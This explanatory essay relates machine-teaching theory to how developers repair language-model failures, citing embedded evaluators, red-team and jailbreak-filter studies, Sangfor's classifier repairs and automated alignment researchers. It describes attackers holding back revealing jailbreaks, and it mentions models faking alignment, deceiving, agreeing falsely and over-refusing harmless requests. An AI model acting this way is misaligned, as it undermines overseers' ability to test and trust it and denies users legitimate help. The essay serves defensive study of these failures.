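Outside testers can sometimes do what a teacher does and vary one condition at a time. According to a survey of pre-release testing by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the UK AI Security Institute received an early version of a model in September 2025, looked for signs of misalignment such as attempts at self-preservation, and checked its findings by changing key features of the test environment. A report that a model misbehaved in one setting fits many explanations, but if the behaviour disappears when the tester changes only one feature, most of them can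 be ruled out. People in Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment found changing one feature at a time the hardest step to do systematically.

Developers have since promised some evaluators much closer access. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories, and OpenAI made a similar promise (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

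Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) lists what Anthropic expects of outside evaluators. They need to be able to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to be aligned. They also need independence from the company, freedom to publish, and access that includes how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work.

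An evaluator who knows what a model has already trained on can teach it more effectively, because they can better guess which example would change its behaviour most. Withholding the architecture makes that guess harder.

An evaluator inside a company can also look for causes. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. The evaluator can then learn whether an incident was isolated or part of a wider problem. In the Philadelphia case, for example, the developer would learn far more from finding that training had rewarded the model for completing forms than from seeing another false police tip. Teaching theory doesn't cover such a finding, because it isn't a labelled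 example, but the developer can use it to change the training.

These evaluators mainly provide judgements, however. In October and November 2026, METR published reviews of two sections of an Anthropic risk report and an account of a three-week stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. Such documents help outsiders decide how far to trust a developer. Fixing the problems the evaluators find depends on the material they pass on inside the company, which may be much richer.

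Publication rules affect what readers can infer when an evaluator reports no problem. Anthropic's system has three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Those in the higher two don't, but the company can require narrow redactions, which the evaluators may criticise publicly. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Commercial ties could also put pressure on evaluators. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter.

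When an evaluation mentions no problem, its readers must work out what the absence means, as a recursive-teaching learner must when it receives no examples. METR has proposed that developers disclose redactions and limits on access, which would let readers tell when the absence of a reported problem is informative.

### Friendly testers and attackers after release

Braverman and colleagues' symmetric suppliers reflect the view that feedback on deployed models is milder than worst-case theory assumes. Users report the failures they happen to encounter, and few are trying to prolong the developer's work. Even people who try to make a model fail usually don't know how it will change in response, so they can't work out which failure would teach it least. The experiments lend some support to this view. Wallace and colleagues paid workers bonuses for fooling the model, and over 20 rounds it still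 learned more from their sentences than from ordinary ones. Self-RedTeam also helped against attack programs not used in training. One such program, which refines its prompts step by step, succeeded against Qwen 2.5 14B 21.8% of the time before training and 10.8% after.

The opposing argument is that attackers adapt to every repair. *GPT-Red* warns that models trained on limited collections of attacks can overfit to the patterns in them and remain vulnerable to adversaries who change their approach. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an attack program that plans over several turns of conversation succeeded against the Qwen models 76% to 88% of the time before repair, and still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time afterward.

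After a model is released, attackers may also behave like the worst-case adversary because, unlike friendly testers, they benefit from holding back their most revealing attacks. Someone who knows several ways to defeat a model, and expects the developer to fix each one after it is used, does best to use the least revealing first. In filter (a), that again means starting at level 1,000 and working down, which could give the attacker 600 successes instead of one.

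The mistake bound assumes that the learner is corrected after every mistake, so it doesn't protect a developer against attackers who stay hidden. An attacker can repeat a successful attack indefinitely if nobody notices it. A red team reports the failures it finds before release, and each report at least rules out the current model. After release, the developer has to detect failures before it can learn from them, and a careful attacker will try to avoid detection.

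Before release, most red teams resemble a supplier of arbitrary counterexamples. The failures they report are usually real, but they over-report those that are easy to find or severe, so a developer should plan for reports that fall between random and worst-case. A red team comes closer to a cooperative teacher if it also reports permitted behavior that is close to a violation, varies conditions until it finds what causes a failure, and can test how the model changes after training. Embedded evaluators may have the access to do this, but it would have to become part of their job. Once a model is public, developers should expect adversarial counterexamples from anyone who profits by defeating it repeatedly, and milder but still one-sided ones from everyone else.

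## How many examples it takes to repair a model

Even if a red team chose its reports as carefully as a cooperative teacher, some learners would need far more reports than others, depending on what they assume. Suppose each request has 1,000 yes-or-no features, and there are 20 lists of five features each. The target rule blocks any request that has all the features on at least one list. Each list can stand for a failure class, a group of failures that share a cause and that one repair could remove. Assume the labels are correct, and the learner is consistent and knows there are 20 lists.

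Under Goldman and Kearns's bound for filters of this kind, a teacher needs at most 120 examples, one for each of the 100 listed features and one for each of the 20 lists. For each list, the teacher shows one request that has exactly the five features on the list and should be blocked, and five requests that each lack a different one of those features and should be allowed.

If an adversary chooses the counterexamples, the repair could take many more of them. There are 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 / 120 possible lists of five features, or about 8.25 × 10^12, which is roughly 2^42.9. Picking 20 of them in order gives about 2^858 possibilities. The order doesn't matter, so dividing by 20!, or about 2^61, leaves about 2^797 rules. The halving algorithm therefore makes at most 797 mistakes.

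That figure depends on the learner knowing that every list has exactly five features, which the teacher's 120 examples don't require. If the learner knew only that there were 20 lists, it would have up to 2^19,939 rules to consider, and halving would guarantee only that it made fewer than 20,000 mistakes. A learner that knows the length of the lists also needs fewer examples from the teacher. Twenty blocked requests are enough, each with only the five features of one list, because no other list of five fits inside such a request.

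### The list that nobody has found

If no two lists share a feature, the number of examples a teacher needs depends as follows on what the learner takes for granted:

| What the learner takes for granted | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| 20 lists, each with five features | 20 |
| 20 lists of any length | 25 |
| Any number of lists, each with at most five features | about 80 |
| Any number of lists of any length | about 95 trillion |

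The second figure is well below Goldman and Kearns's 120 because one allowed request can contain four features from every list and so test all 20 lists at once. Five such requests replace the 100 allowed requests that test the lists separately.

If the learner doesn't know how many lists there are, the teacher also has to rule out a twenty-first. An allowed request can have as many as 980 features, missing just one from each list, and it rules out every further list that fits inside it. If no list can have more than five features, about 60 such requests can be enough. If lists can have any length, the 980 features of one such request could be the twenty-first list. Adding that list would change the label of only that request, so the teacher has to show every such request. There are 5^20 of them, or about 95 trillion.

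Goldman and Kearns's bound depends on the learner knowing the number of lists. Jackson and Tomkins's version of the teaching model lets the teacher also pass on a little trusted information, such as the number of lists. A developer repairing a language model can't do this, because nobody knows how many failure classes the model has or how complicated an undiscovered one might be. Developers can therefore use reports to remove the known classes, but not to prove that no others remain.

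A learner that blocks as little as its examples allow doesn't need to know how many lists there are. It learns the target from 20 blocked requests, one for each list. But if the supplier had found only 19, the learner would stop there, and nothing in the examples would show that one was missing.

If reports arrive like random draws, a developer can use a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised to estimate the chance that the next report belongs to a new class of failure. The chance is roughly the number of classes reported exactly once, divided by the number of reports. If 100 reports include eight classes that have come up only once, the chance is about 8%. The estimate fails when testers favour certain kinds of failure or attackers hold some back, and it doesn't measure how harmful the unseen classes are.

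### One report and a thousand variants

Developers often use a second model to turn a single report into many examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on six known strategies for getting harmful answers out of a language model, starting with one successful example of each. A second model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, summarised the strategy behind each example and tried to write 1,000 variants that applied it to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues added an equal number of harmless prompts and used the mixture to train an input filter, a smaller model that checks each request before the main model answers it. They didn't change the main model.

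Peng and colleagues then tested the filter on harmful requests that hadn't appeared in training. Averaged over three main models, the attacks' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 when they used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 when they used altered versions that the filter was not trained on. When the researchers trained the filter on repeated copies of the single example instead of its variants, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with all the variants.

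The single report per strategy corresponds to the 20 blocked requests in the filter with 20 lists. One example per class is enough if the learner already knows what else belongs to the class, and here the second model supplied that knowledge, though imperfectly. Peng and colleagues found many variants that had lost the original strategy or the harmful request, so a model trained on them receives some wrong labels. A wrong label can ruin a minimal teaching set, but the filter still worked, probably because most of the thousand variants were sound.

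Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold so that the system refused about as many training prompts as before, and refusals of real chat messages rose only slightly. They think the increase was small partly because the test messages came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. That collection had also been filtered for inappropriate content, so it probably contained few harmless messages that look harmful, the kind an overcautious filter is most likely to block by mistake.

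The method also requires the developer to recognise a harmful answer after the system has sent it, which Peng and colleagues assume is possible. They warn that rapid repair may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm.

### Repairs to a filter in daily use

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a similar process in a commercial filter from the security company Sangfor, whose staff co-wrote the paper. Sangfor's staff start each repair by confirming at least 30 examples of a new threat. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. When the threat is a new kind of harmful content, all the harmless examples are near misses on the same topic.

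The system next runs the current filter on these examples. It keeps every one that the filter gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the others, for a total of 50% to 70%. It then trains a new filter from the base model on everything it has kept so far, including the data for earlier threats. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time.

Ming and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the training examples for two threats, requests for help with gambling and harmful requests in a particular disguise:

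| Training examples for the new threat | Gambling: harmful requests caught | Gambling: harmless requests blocked | Disguise: harmful requests caught | Disguise: harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before the repairs | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Only those the filter got wrong or was unsure about | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
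| Those plus a selection of the others | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The filter in the last row used 2,740 examples for gambling and 2,235 for the disguise, and did about as well as with all 4,000. Dropping the examples it already handled confidently made the filter worse, in line with Kaushik and colleagues' results.

Repairing the filter against one threat did little to improve it against the others. Ming and colleagues measure performance with an F1 score, which falls both when the filter misses harmful requests and when it blocks harmless ones. For one type of disguise, the score rose from 58 out of 100 to 69 after five repairs aimed at other threats, and then to 97 after the repair aimed at that disguise. The score for gambling rose from 52 to 60 over three unrelated repairs, and then to 99 after the gambling repair. In the theory, the number of examples needed to teach independent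 parts is the sum of the numbers needed for each, and these threats behaved much like independent parts.

The tests used real customer traffic that Sangfor had kept out of training. Ming and colleagues also rebuilt three published attacks as a check, and the final filter scored between 92 and 97 on them. On six general benchmarks, the final version scored between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than the first, so six repairs did no visible damage to the filter's other work. These results come from a small classifier with 1.7 billion parameters that only has to sort requests. Repairing a model that also has to answer them may have more side effects.

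From April to June 2026, Sangfor faced 15 new threats, about one every four days. The system closed 14 of them. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. The steady arrival of new threats also suggests that the number of lists isn't fixed, so a developer can try to repair each class before the next one appears but has no final total to work towards.

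### Training the model itself

Some repairs take very few examples because the model already has the right behaviour. Developers often train a finished model further for a special purpose, and this can weaken its safety training. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that one safety example then restores the lost behaviour in five models without making them less useful, however many harmful examples caused the damage. The model may be choosing between little more than two rules, its old behaviour and its new one, and any example on which two rules disagree is enough to separate them. The same reasoning does not apply to a failure that the model never handled correctly, because it has no earlier correct behaviour to restore.

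The choice of examples matters here too. According to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), examples in which the model refuses a harmful request are particularly effective at preserving safety during further training, though the reason is unverified. Refusals also have a cost that grows with their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on sets of 256 to 2,048 safety examples. The responses in the sets consisted of a plain refusal, an explanation of why the request was harmful, or both. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that look harmful, from a benchmark called XSTest, that the model still answered:

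| Safety examples | Plain refusals only | Refusals with reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |

With 2,048 plain refusals, the share fell to 16%. After only 256 plain refusals, the model already answered no more than 3% of requests on two tests of truly harmful requests. The later examples therefore had almost nothing left to repair and mostly taught the model to refuse more widely, as reports that all carry one label tend to do. A teacher who gives reasons can state which part of a request mattered, while one limited to labels has to show it with near misses. That may be why training on reasons alone did so much less harm, although the model trained on 256 reasons still answered 6% of harmful requests on one of the tests.

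*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system that repairs a model from one example of a failure and generates the near misses itself. An AI agent proposes a hypothesis about what triggered the failure and writes 20 harmful queries that fit it, along with 20 harmless counterparts. It then tests the model on them and uses the results to propose further hypotheses. After ten rounds, it has between 2,000 and 2,400 queries, and about 70% of them go into training. The system sets aside some whole hypotheses for testing, so the final test includes types of query that the model hasn't trained on.

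*A3* aimed for a failure rate below 5% and a loss of at most 1% on capability tests. After Qwen-2.5-7B was trained to stop agreeing with users' false claims, it still failed on 5.3% of the queries from held-out hypotheses and was needlessly defensive on 1.1% of the harmless ones. On an independent benchmark for the same fault, its failure rate fell only from 68% to 42%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that queries from the same generator as the training data make an easier test than queries from elsewhere. Putting 20 selected examples in the model's prompt, without any training, left a failure rate of 35% on the held-out hypotheses.

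To repair another failure, Zhang, Sleight and Benton tried a method similar to paying testers more for finding worse failures. They generated ten times as many prompts as they needed and trained on the 10% that drew the worst responses. The model still failed on 12.7% of the queries from held-out hypotheses. They attribute the weaker result to not adapting the prompts to earlier results and not adjusting the training mixture.

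The repair's effect on the rest of the model varied a great deal. Qwen's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, hardly changed, but the random-mixture settings tuned for Qwen cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 46% to 12%. To prevent this, the agent used ordinary data for 85% of the training. That left little training for the repair, and the improvement was much smaller than with Qwen. The number of examples one model needs may therefore be a poor predictor of how many another can be trained on without losing other abilities.

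### Automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, went further and let AI agents choose the training method as well as the data. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception and excessive agreement with the user. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. For each failure, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark secret. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the original model on the secret benchmark.

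One method for reducing deception used between 2,000 and 2,600 examples. Some came in pairs that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so only the statement's truth could explain why the correct answers differed. Without being told to teach with near misses, the agents used matched pairs of some kind in more than half of the 1,601 methods they proposed.

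Larger training sets didn't raise the scores. In an experiment on excessive agreement, agents that could use any data but only ordinary training closed 4.5% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Agents that could also train the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%, and agents with no restriction on method closed 26.4%. The teaching dimension is defined for a fixed kind of learner, but in this experiment changing the training method helped more than changing the data, although the comparison rests on one run of each kind.

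Chen and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and had Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures at once by changing only the training data. Its best set had about 2,400 examples, or 240 per failure. After training on them, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. By comparison, the developers of the open model Tülu 3 used about 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

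The figure of 2,400 examples leaves out some of the work behind the repair. The early version had already received some training on alignment-relevant data, and the agent spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 solutions to find the winning set. The 65% is the agent's score on the audit it was trying to improve, and neither score covers failures outside the ten.

Repairs aimed at a single test usually worked only on that test. In one experiment on resisting instructions hidden in a document, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents could see. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of one gap and made the other 11.9% worse. A developer whose reports all come from one source could easily fix the reported cases and wrongly conclude that the whole filter was fixed.

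When agents worked on ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues rejected 73 versions for side effects, 69 of which refused too many harmless requests. The best rejected version scored 48.0 for safety, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted one, so without the check on refusals the agents would have appeared to repair more than twice as much.

### Reports, training examples and rounds

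The experiments count different things, so it can be true both that a repair took one example and that it took thousands. Peng and colleagues used one report per failure class, and Sangfor used at least 30. These figures are closest to the recursive teaching dimension, where each list needs only one example because the learner can fill in the rest. In these experiments language models filled in the rest, and they did it poorly for the language they were weakest in.

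The teaching dimension corresponds more closely to the number of training examples, which includes cases the learner already gets right. Goldman and Kearns's method uses six examples for a list of five features. Sangfor's filter trained on 2,000 to 2,800 examples for each threat, about 400 times as many. Neural networks learn gradually and forget, and generated examples overlap heavily, so it is unsurprising that the filter used far more examples than the theory requires. The ratio is rough because nobody knows how many conditions a real threat contains.

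Each retrained model that a developer tests is like a proposal in Angluin's equivalence queries. Sangfor's system hands a threat to staff after two failed rounds, while Chen and colleagues' agents submitted dozens or hundreds of models. But the agents received scores instead of counterexamples, so they learned much less from each failed attempt than the theory assumes.

None of these experiments measures the mistake bound. Measuring it would require an adversary who sees each repaired model and keeps choosing the least helpful failure. Peng and colleagues instead fixed their altered strategies before training the filter. Sangfor's live traffic probably comes closest, because real attackers can respond to each new version, but most customers aren't trying to prolong the repairs.

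At Sangfor's rates, repairing 20 failure classes would take at least 600 confirmed reports, 40,000 to 56,000 training examples and about 40 hours of staff time, which a developer could easily manage. The estimate assumes that somebody has already found all 20 classes and that they are no harder to repair than Sangfor's.

Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a limit on their approach, because agents can't improve a score that doesn't exist. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation from those of earlier ones. This might find some classes of failure before any user does, but the training data would consist of failures that somebody had already noticed. They also suggest tools that turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a full test, which would shorten the time between a first report and a repair.
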